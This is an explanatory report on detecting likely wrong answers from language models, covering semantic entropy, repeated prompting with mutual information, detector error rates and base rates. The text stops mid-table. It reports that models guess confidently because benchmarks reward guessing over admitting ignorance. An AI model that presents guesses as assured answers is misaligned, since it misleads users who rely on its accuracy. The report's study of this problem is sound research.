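# Detecting likely wrong answers from language models: estimated knowledge gaps and statistical guarantees

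## Wrong answers, detectors and the two errors a detector can make

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text, such as a question, and continues it one piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and all sometimes give false answers in the same assured tone as true ones. A wrong-answer detector is a separate procedure that gives each answer a score. A higher score means the answer is more likely wrong. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the detector flags the answer, and the system withholds it or sends it to a person to check. All other answers go to the user.

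Many detectors estimate the knowledge gap, which is how far the model lacks the knowledge needed to answer a question. Researchers have also used statistical methods to make guarantees about what a detector flags, for instance that it flags at most one in ten right answers. These guarantees are easy to misread, mostly because a detector's error rate can be defined in several ways.

### How a model comes to answer

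Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could add next. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer A, made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, is therefore a product:

$$P(A \mid Q) = P(t_1 \mid Q)\times P(t_2 \mid Q, t_1)\times\cdots\times P(t_n \mid Q, t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

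where Q is the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked for the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug. Sometimes it answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Suppose the model put a probability of 0.6 on the final C and 0.4 on the D. Four answers in ten would then be wrong, with the same question and the same instructions every time, and the wrong ones would read just as well as the right ones.

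This procedure does not look up facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why a model can write fluently about things it doesn't know. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them well, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model can learn that a question about a birthday calls for a date, but if the person's birthday never appeared in training, any date it gives is a guess among 365. In a simplified mathematical setting, they prove that a model trained only to predict the next word will get such facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models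 rarely get them wrong.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and to some extent it does. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to prefer a model that guesses. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

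The best current models recall many more facts than those 2025 models, but they still guess. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall across fields such as law, health and software, Claude Fable 5.2 has the top accuracy, 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate" for the test, which is more than half for this model because it divides the wrong answers by only the 21% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Both figures are accurate, but they have different denominators, and denominators also cause most of the confusion about detectors.

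### Wrong answers, hallucinations and confabulations

A wrong answer is one that is false, however the model came to give it. "Hallucination" usually means something narrower. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. The second part of this definition includes some true statements. For example, if a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds an accurate date that is missing from its source, the date counts as a hallucination.

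In practice, many researchers use "hallucination" for any error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, labels every answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and then drops the abstentions. In its results, "hallucination" therefore means any wrong answer, whatever its cause.

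Whether to drop the abstentions matters because a detector can look good by flagging answers that already express doubt. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors built on uncertainty estimates and found that the highest average scores went to answers in which the model openly admitted doubt.

Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it may change if the model is run again with a different random seed. The Sotorasib answer is one example, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a clearer one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. In contrast, a model that has absorbed a popular misconception from its training data will repeat the same false answer every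 time. That answer is wrong but not a confabulation, and a detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers will miss it.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that persists no matter how one rephrases the question. From here on, this report uses the word in its older sense, which is still current, for example in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

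### What a detector can see

Some detectors need only the text of the answers. They may ask the model how confident it is, or draw several answers to the same question and compare them. Others use the token probabilities, on the reasoning that a model is less certain of any one continuation when it spreads its probability over many. Semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, can be computed with or without token probabilities. The detectors that need the most access to the model use its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes internally to produce each token.

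Which of these is available depends on who runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read all of them, but customers of the large commercial providers see much less. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never supplied token probabilities, OpenAI stopped doing so with its GPT-5 models, and Google supplied them for only the 20 most likely tokens. The Google figure may be out of date, because *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none. For much of the commercial market, then, a customer's detector has to work from text.

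Detectors that see only a model's text can do about as well on average as those that use its internals. The usual measure for comparing detectors is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 0.661 for text-only detectors, 0.665 for those that use token probabilities and 0.659 for those that use hidden states. Hidden-state detectors produced the highest results on most types of task in the benchmark, but their AUROCs on that model ranged from 0.567 to 0.755, so the benefit of access depends on the method. Among text-only methods, comparing repeated answers (0.68 to 0.69) beat asking the model for its confidence (0.58).

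### False alarms and missed wrong answers

A detector can flag a right answer, which is a false alarm, or release a wrong one, which is a missed wrong answer. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, define two rates to go with these errors. In the notation of conditional probability they are

$$\text{false alarm rate} = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{right}), \qquad \text{detection rate} = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{wrong})$$

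so the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that get a flag, and the detection rate is the share of wrong answers that get one. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Statisticians speak of Type I and Type II errors, but which label belongs to which mistake depends on the hypothesis a paper starts from, and papers on this subject start from opposite ones. The plain names are safer.

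Lowering the threshold catches more wrong answers but also raises more false alarms. Choosing a sensible threshold requires a calibration set, a collection of questions whose answers someone has already marked right or wrong. If the set contains 100 right answers and 20 of them score above the threshold, about 20% of future right answers should also score above it, as long as the future questions resemble those in the set. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli set out to control false alarms, which involve only right answers, so their calibration set needs only questions that the model answers correctly. Measuring the detection rate requires wrong answers too.

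Answers can be marked incorrectly. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli mark answers by how much their wording overlaps with a reference answer, while the OpenHalDet benchmark uses another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to mark them. The overlap test can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded unusually, and this mistake affects every rate computed from the marks.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not determine the rate of false alarms or misses at any one threshold. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 can have few false alarms and many misses, or the reverse, depending on the threshold.

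An experiment in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues illustrates the trade-off between the two errors. GPT-5 answered each SimpleQA question twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed, which amounts to a very simple text-only detector. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 49% to 42%, while the share answered wrongly, calculated from the published scores, fell from 44% to 14%. The check therefore removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and about one in seven of the right ones. A quarter of the answers it let through were still wrong.

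### The same detector on 1,000 answers

A better detector might catch 90% of wrong answers and flag 20% of right ones. The columns below show its results on 1,000 answers when the model got 300 wrong and when it got only 50 wrong.

| | 300 wrong answers | 50 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (90%) | 270 | 45 |
| Right answers flagged (20%) | 140 | 190 |
| All flagged answers | 410 | 235 |
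| **Share of flagged answers that are wrong** | **66%** | **19%** |
| Wrong answers released | 30 | 5 |
| Right answers released | 560 | 760 |
| All released answers | 590 | 765 |
| **Share of released answers that are wrong** | **5.1%** | **0.65%** |

The detector is identical in both columns. With 300 errors to find, two flags in three are correct. With 50, four flags in five are false alarms, simply because there are now 950 right answers for it to misjudge. The share of wrong answers before any detection is the base rate, and it enters through a short formula:

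$$\frac{\text{wrong answers flagged}}{\text{right answers flagged}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{right answers}} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

Here the last fraction is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 4.5, whatever those odds were to begin with. If 300 answers are wrong and 700 are right, the detector gives nearly two correct flags per false alarm. If 50 are wrong and 950 are right, it gives 45 correct flags and 190 false alarms, or about one to four. Whether catching those 45 errors justifies 190 needless checks depends on who does the checking and how much harm an error would do.

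This example is generous. A detector that catches 90% of wrong answers and flags 20% of correct ones would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.85. In OpenHalDet's results for its four main models, averaged by task type, no detector reached 0.85 except on tool use, where the model has to call a piece of software correctly.

Real base rates can be lower than 5%. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that look for fabricated references in academic papers, and takes 1% to 5% as a realistic share of fabricated references. At a base rate of 2%, only 4.0% of the flags raised by GPT-5.1 are correct. The formula above implies that GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a genuine one. Even the best tool raises four or five false alarms for every fabricated reference it catches when the base rate is 1% to 2%. The 1% to 5% range is an estimate and may be too high. One count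 found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, which is about 1% of papers and a much smaller share of individual references.

The base rate of wrong answers can also be very high. For the compact models in *HalluScan* (2026), it is 93% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to make models answer wrongly, and 74% on open factual questions, compared with 2.5% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. Suppose the detector in the table kept its two rates on TruthfulQA, which is optimistic. More than 98% of its flags would be correct, but 62% of the answers it released would still be wrong because there would be so few right answers to release.

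A statistical guarantee can cap the false alarm rate, set a minimum detection rate, or cap the released-answer error rate, which is the share of unflagged answers that are wrong. A useless detector can meet any one of these guarantees. Flagging nothing produces no false alarms, and flagging everything catches every wrong answer and releases none. The false alarm rate is calculated only from correct answers and the detection rate only from wrong ones, so a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect either. The released-answer error rate depends on both kinds of answer, which is why it fell from 5.1% to 0.65% in the table even though the detector stayed the same.

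## What a knowledge gap is and how it differs from ambiguity

A knowledge gap is the distance between the answers a model gives to a question and the answers it would give if it had the relevant knowledge. Those better answers aren't available for a new question, so a detector has to estimate the gap from the model's behavior. The obvious first method is to ask the question many times and measure how much the answers vary, but this fails badly for some questions.

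Suppose someone asks a model ten times to name a city in France and gets answers such as Paris, Lyon, Nantes and Lille. Every answer is right, so the variety doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge. But if the same model gives ten different dates for an obscure chemist's birthday, at least nine of them are wrong.

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge and aleatoric if it comes from the question itself, for example because several answers are right. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, because even a perfectly informed model, asked to name a French city, could answer Paris one time and Lyon the next. The two are hard to separate completely in practice, so *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses factual and mathematical questions with clear-cut answers, and notes that some ambiguity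 may remain even there.

### Why variety alone cannot reveal a gap

The standard measure of spread is entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over a model's answers, measured in nats. A model that picks evenly among 365 French towns has an entropy of ln 365, or 5.9 nats, and so does a model that picks evenly among the 365 days of the year. Semantic entropy, which first groups answers by meaning, is also 5.9 nats for both. But if every town is an equally good answer and only one day is correct, the first model has no knowledge gap, while the second is guessing.

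Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this problem is general. For any spread of answers over K possibilities, one possible truth would make the model's gap zero, and another would make it at least ln K. A score computed only from the spread can't distinguish these cases. They also prove that high entropy implies a large gap when a question has exactly one right answer, which explains why entropy works well on trivia.

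*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how much this matters, using three versions of each of 539 factual questions. One version had a single right answer, and another accepted any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). Averaged across five models, all 16 uncertainty scores were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones when several answers were acceptable. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and asking the model for its confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. On two of the smaller models, however, some methods did slightly better with several right answers.

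The third version left out a detail, so nobody could answer it without asking what it meant. The models almost never responded with a clarifying question. They consistently answered one reading, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. "Ambiguity" can therefore raise the scores, when a question has several right answers, or lower them, when the question is unclear. The rest of this section is about clear questions with several right answers.

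### The gap as a divergence

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, give the gap an exact definition. Let m(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and p\*(a) the probability of that answer under the truth. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$D(m \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_a m(a)\,\ln\frac{m(a)}{p^*(a)}$$

The gap is zero when the distributions match, as they do for the French towns, and grows when the model often gives answers that are rare under the truth. For the birthday, suppose the true distribution puts 99% on the right date and spreads the last 1% over the others. A model that guesses evenly among all dates then has a gap of 4.6 nats. The 1% is needed because the gap is infinite if the model ever gives an answer whose true probability is zero. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues avoid this by treating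 the truth as a distribution over text, in which false statements are unlikely but possible.

A question like "name a city" has no obvious true distribution over answers, so researchers have to choose one. Tomov and colleagues count how often each answer appears in Wikipedia with the question's key words. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 matches for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so their true distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. They also take the divergence in the opposite direction from Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, D(p\* ‖ m), which penalizes a model for leaving out right answers. A model that answers Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% never gives a wrong answer, but its gap is about 0.35 nats by Abbasi Yadkori's definition and 0.9 by Tomov's. A gap in this technical sense is therefore related to the chance of a wrong answer but not equivalent to it.

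### Asking again with an answer in the prompt

One round of answers cannot show whether a model's answers vary because it doesn't know the answer or because the question has several correct ones, so Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues use two rounds. They ask the question, then ask it again with the model's first answer added to the prompt in the form "One answer to question Q is ...". The idea is that the model will tend to copy that answer if it doesn't know a correct one, and should otherwise be unaffected by it.

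The demonstrations use an exaggerated version, in which the prompt repeats one answer up to 100 times. They compare the probabilities of two answers, rescaled to total 100%. For the capital of the UK, London starts at almost exactly 100% and is still at about 96% after the prompt has repeated 100 times that the answer is Paris. For Ireland's national instrument, the harp starts at 94% and uilleann pipes at 6%. Repeating the wrong answer, uilleann pipes, quickly drives the harp to nearly zero. When the question is to name a city in the UK, repeating Manchester leaves London with a fairly large probability, because the model has learned that both answers are right.

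One proposed explanation for the pattern uses a simplified attention head, the part of a language model that sets how much weight each piece of the prompt gets. If the question was common in training, it receives most of the weight and the model produces the stored answer. If the question was rare, the weight goes to the repeated statement and the model copies it. The repeated statement's total weight in this explanation grows with the number of copies, so enough repetition can overwhelm even a familiar question.

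### Mutual information as a lower bound

The size of this effect can be expressed as mutual information, which measures how much the earlier answer reveals about the new one. Write m(a, b) for the probability that the model first answers a and then, with a in the prompt, answers b. Write m₁ and m₂ for the overall probabilities of the earlier and the new answer. Then

$$I = \sum_{a,b} m(a,b)\,\ln\frac{m(a,b)}{m_1(a)\,m_2(b)}$$

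Suppose the model first answers a question with A or B with equal probability. If the new answer doesn't depend on the earlier one, each of the four pairs AA, AB, BA and BB has probability 0.25, every logarithm is ln 1, and I is 0. If the new answer repeats the earlier one 90% of the time, AA and BB each have probability 0.45, and AB and BA each have probability 0.05. Then I = 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.37 nats.

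| Chance that the new answer repeats the earlier one | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% (the earlier answer has no effect) | 0 |
| 70% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% (the model usually switches) | 0.37 |

To connect this number to the gap, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues assume that true answers are independent. London is the capital of the UK whatever the prompt claims, so the true probability of an answer should stay the same when an earlier answer is added:

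$$p^*(b \mid \text{question}, a) = p^*(b \mid \text{question})$$

The assumption covers only reasonable responses to the question. An earlier "answer" that is one step of a longer solution, or an instruction to ignore the question, would change what should come next. Under the assumption they prove that the gap, measured over pairs of answers, is at least I. The reason is easiest to see if one splits the gap into parts:

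$$D(m \,\|\, p^* \times p^*) = I + D(m_1 \,\|\, p^*) + D(m_2 \,\|\, p^*)$$

A divergence is never negative, so the left side can't be smaller than I. The truth p\* appears on the right only in the last two terms, so we can compute I without knowing it.

The same equation shows that the bound can miss a knowledge gap. A model that gives the same wrong birthday every time has I = 0, because answers that never vary can't depend on each other. The whole gap is then in the terms that nobody can compute. I is also 0 for a model that guesses a new random date each time, regardless of the date in the prompt. This model has no knowledge of the birthday and its entropy is as high as possible, but the method would give it the best possible score. A small I is therefore not evidence of knowledge, because the method detects ignorance only when the model's answers depend on the answers in the prompt.

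A large I proves a gap over pairs of answers, but not over single answers. Suppose that A and B in the table are Paris and Lyon and that the truth puts half its probability on each. With 90% copying, I is 0.37 and the other two terms are zero, so every answer is right and there is no gap in the answers taken one at a time. The model departs from the truth only by tending to repeat itself. Switching raises I as much as copying does, as the last row of the table shows. A person who is told that Paris is one answer and then asked again might name a different city to be helpful, and a model that has learned to do this would be flagged. Treating a large I as a sign that the first answer is wrong therefore requires, besides the theorem, the empirical claim that models copy because they lack knowledge.

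### Estimating it from ten answers

A model can produce an enormous number of different answers, so the sum has to be estimated from a sample.

1. Draw ten answers to the question.
2. Merge answers whose wording overlaps enough, and add up their probabilities. From the draws London, London, "London, UK", Paris and Berlin, the merged answers might be London at 0.7, Paris at 0.1 and Berlin at 0.05.
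3. Rescale these so that they add up to one: 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06.
4. Put each merged answer into the prompt in turn, and read off the probabilities that the model now gives to all of them. Merge and rescale these too.
5. Compute I from the results.

Step 4 requires token probabilities, which many commercial providers no longer supply. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the same procedure to computer programs.

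The sample will miss some possible answers. Their total probability is the missing mass, and Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for it. Let Î be the estimate from k samples, with small constants added inside the logarithm to keep it stable. Let N be the number of answer pairs that carry nearly all the probability, and s the probability that they leave out. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

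$$I \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat I - \left(\frac{1}{k} + \bigl(1+\ln(1+kN)\bigr)(s+\varepsilon)\right), \qquad \varepsilon = E[\text{missing mass}] + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{k}}$$

With ten samples, this guarantee is uninformative because the minimum it gives is below zero, and mutual information is never negative. At 95% confidence with N at 100, even assuming that no probability is missing, the formula subtracts about 4.4 nats from an estimate that can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. Certifying that a value like 0.37 is above zero would take about 5,000 samples for a single question. The experiments also set the stabilizing constants to zero, which the theorem doesn't permit. In practice, the estimate is therefore a score like any other, and its threshold has to come from a calibration set.

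### How well the score works

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues tested the score on Gemini 1.0 Pro with trivia questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, limiting the test to short answers. The score separated right answers from wrong ones better than either the probability of the model's top answer or asking the model whether its answer was true. It performed almost the same as semantic entropy. Most of these questions have one right answer, and even when there were several, the model usually gave one of them a much higher probability than the others.

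They then built a more varied test. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to make questions that ask for a type of some entity, and kept the 842 where the model's answers had an entropy above 0.7 nats. They mixed these with 842 questions from each trivia dataset in turn. Mutual information did better than semantic entropy on both mixtures. With thresholds set for an error rate of 5% on the TriviaQA mixture and 15% on the AmbigQA mixture, the semantic entropy method withheld nearly every answer to the high-entropy questions, while the mutual information method released many more and made few mistakes. On a much smaller model, Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, semantic entropy did slightly better on the trivia questions alone, by at most about three percentage points on AmbigQA, but mutual information again did better on the mixtures.

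The mixtures favor the new score because the WordNet questions were chosen for their high entropy and the model almost always answered them correctly. Any method that doesn't penalize varied answers would gain on them. The test still shows that a single threshold on entropy fails when a system receives both kinds of question, as most real systems do.

Tomov and colleagues ran a harder test on six open models, using two datasets of questions with several right answers, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They checked how well each score ranks questions by the size of the knowledge gap. Their measure is interpreted like an AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers the six models.

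| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |

Repeated prompting was designed for questions with several right answers, but it did no better than semantic entropy on them. Both were close to guessing on MAQA\*. The test may explain some of this. Tomov and colleagues rank questions by how far a model's answers diverge from Wikipedia frequencies, and a model can diverge widely while giving only right answers. Their datasets also don't mix questions that have one right answer with questions that have several, and the original experiments found the advantage of repeated prompting on such mixtures. The two results are compatible if repeated prompting can detect that a question has several right answers but can't measure the model's knowledge of them.

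### Whether a model that knows resists suggestion

Tomov and colleagues also call the method's assumptions about model behavior unrealistic, and cite research on what models do when the prompt contradicts their knowledge. Newer evidence suggests that knowing the answer does give a model some resistance to contradictory text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested a Llama model with text that contradicted its answers. The model followed the text on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and on 57% of those it had got right. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but this one is too small for a good detector. If following the text counted as a flag, a flag would multiply the odds of a wrong answer by only about 1.5 (83/57).

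*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) used a stricter standard of knowledge, testing Qwen3.5-27B on 300 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. Without any advice, the model got about 1% of them wrong. A bare note naming a wrong option raised the error rate to 11% when it came in the system message and to 22% when it came just before the model answered. With a persuasive false argument attached, the error rate reached 67%. Wording also mattered, with errors ranging from 6.6% for a hedged note from "another participant" to 50% for an assertive note from the session organizer, both placed after the options. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) also found that misleading text turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, often given with high certainty.

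These results refute the strong claim that a model that knows the answer is not swayed by wrong answers in its prompt. They are a smaller problem for the method, because it puts only the model's own answers into the prompt. On a question like Ni's, the model would produce a wrong answer about once in a hundred attempts. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the earlier answer, which is 0.056 nats for a 99-to-1 split, so the score would stay low even if the model copied every wrong answer. The method is safe on such questions mainly because the model rarely produces the misleading answer.

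That protection disappears when a question has several right answers, because the model then produces many different answers, and each goes into the prompt. Two papers suggest that models may copy in this case too. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that asking a model again, or agreeing with it, corrected almost none of its wrong answers, while stating a specific answer changed many, whether the stated answer was right or wrong. When two of the models switched from a wrong answer to the right one they had been shown, 70% to 91% of their new answers copied it word for word. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models stick to an earlier answer more strongly when they can see it in the prompt. A model that knows twenty French cities might therefore repeat Lyon because Lyon is in the prompt, and get a high score for it. The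 best evidence against this worry is the WordNet result, which comes from one model family, Gemini 1.0.

Models also differ greatly in how easily a prompt can change their answers. Ni cites a measurement by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If Gemini's answers are as hard to change when it doesn't know, repeated prompting would give it low scores whether or not it was guessing. Kumar and Chopra's figures cover only correct answers, so they don't show whether this happens. Even so, a threshold set on one model can't be used for another.

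## Estimating the gap from repeated answers

A simpler approach than repeated prompting is to ask the same question several times with the same prompt and measure how much the answers vary. It suits questions with a single right answer and needs only the model's text output. Most such detectors sample about ten answers, so they often miss answers the model would give on other runs.

### Semantic entropy

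Semantic entropy takes three steps to calculate.

1. Ask the model the same question N times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. A small language model trained to judge entailment usually makes the comparison.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers and compute the entropy of the shares.

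Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "November 1869" entails "1869", but not the reverse, so a strict test puts them in different groups.

Suppose a model answers ten times when the Suez Canal opened. Seven answers say 1869 in various wordings, two say 1859 and one says 1871. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

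Ten matching answers would score 0, and ten different ones would score ln 10, or 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "1869" would also score 2.30.

Each question has one score, which applies to any answer the model gives. The user may see a separate answer, generated with little randomness, and its score is 0.80 whether the answer is 1869 or 1871.

The shares can come from counting, as here, or from the model's token probabilities, and the results can differ a lot. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered Saudi Arabia five times and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. Counting gives an entropy of 1.50 nats. Token probabilities give only 0.52, because the method adds up the probabilities of all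 ten answers. Saudi Arabia, with a probability of 0.58, is counted five times and gets a share of 89%. If each distinct answer were counted once, Saudi Arabia's share would be 61% and the entropy 1.24. Part of the spread in answers comes from the question's ambiguity, since Kuwait and Qatar also produce oil and host American bases.

### What later tests found

Farquhar and colleagues brought semantic entropy to wide attention with a June 2024 paper in *Nature*. They aimed it at confabulations, the arbitrary errors that change from run to run, and it still detects those well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement, with fifteen answers per question, in which its AUROC was 0.88 on errors that varied between answers but 0.46 on errors where all fifteen agreed. The second figure is slightly worse than guessing because a consistent error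 gets the lowest possible score, while some right answers vary a little. Consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models. The 2026 paper argues that reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before it answers, makes errors even more consistent.

Tests on newer commercial models are discouraging too. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested GPT-5.4 on six text datasets, with ten answers per question, and on cheque images, with twenty. Semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62, mainly because the answers to a question often formed a single group, which gives a score of 0. Among wrongly answered questions, the share with a single group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

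The grouping method may explain part of that 99%. Pawar and colleagues compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of testing for entailment. Texts that differ in a single digit can have almost identical embeddings, and the financial summaries were full of similar names and figures. An entailment test might have separated some of these answers.

Popular misconceptions cause the same problem even with an entailment test. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) drew five answers per question and measured an AUROC of 0.58. Average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the wrong answers varied more, but not enough to be useful.

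A low score isn't evidence of knowledge, either. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times scores 0, the same as one that gives ten identical right answers. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for entropy scores in general and predicts that it will grow as developers train models to decline to answer more often.

A high score also doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the token that settled the answer in nine Qwen and Llama models. In 16% to 47% of wrong outputs, the model had given the right concept a probability of at least 0.2 at that point. If that probability carried over to whole answers, a sample of ten would include the right answer at least 89% of the time. Repeated sampling should catch many of these errors, but in these cases the model has some knowledge of the right answer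 and fails to choose it.

The spread also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Pawar and colleagues found that the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. No temperature suited every dataset. A detector that combined semantic entropy with token probabilities did best on HotpotQA at a temperature of 1.2, but on AmbigQA its AUROC fell from 0.70 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.46 at 1.2.

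Such settings may partly explain an example in *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026). A very small Qwen model chose option D on a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, which implies near certainty. Yet five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, with a semantic entropy of 1.33 nats. Plain sampling from a near-certain distribution would return D almost every time, so the five answers presumably came from looser settings.

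### Why ten answers understate the spread

Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of 20 answers. Its true entropy is ln 20, or 3.00 nats. Ten draws can't form more than ten groups, so the estimate can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. On average, ten draws contain only about eight different answers. The usual formula gives every answer outside the sample a probability of zero, which makes the estimate too low on average for any model whose answers vary.

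McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that the count-based version of semantic entropy is too low in practice. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, measured a related shortfall on four open models. They drew 100 answers per question, counted the distinct meanings, and then counted again in smaller samples. Samples of 10 answers missed an average of 3.65 meanings, and samples of 50 missed an average of 1.54.

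The scores are too low by different amounts, because the shortfall depends on how many rare answers a model would give to each question. Lowering the threshold by a fixed amount therefore can't fully correct for it.

### Counting the meanings that have not appeared

The total probability of the meanings absent from a sample is its missing mass. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

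$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

where N is the number of answers and n₁ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once. To see why it works, set aside one answer and check whether its meaning appears among the others. It will be absent only if that answer was alone in its group. Repeating this for all N answers turns up a new meaning n₁ times, so n₁/N estimates the chance that one more answer would bring a new meaning.

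Strictly, this estimates the missing mass for a sample with one fewer answer. According to McCabe and Huang (2026) in *SENECA*, the resulting bias is at most 1/N, or 0.1 for ten answers. Random error can be larger. The worst-case result they cite implies that the typical error with ten answers can be about 0.25, so the estimate can distinguish a missing mass of 0.1 from one of 0.6, but not from one of 0.2.

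The missing mass also gives a corrected count of meanings. If the K observed meanings account for a share 1 − n₁/N of the probability, and the unseen meanings are about as common as the seen ones, the total number is

$$\hat K = \frac{K}{1 - n_1/N} = \frac{KN}{N - n_1}$$

Unseen meanings are usually rarer than seen ones, so the true number is often higher still.

In the Suez example, one of the three meanings appears only once. Suppose another question produces four answers that share a meaning and six that each have a meaning no other answer shares.

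| | Groups of 7, 2 and 1 | One group of 4, six single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings seen (K) | 3 | 7 |
| Meanings seen once (n₁) | 1 | 6 |
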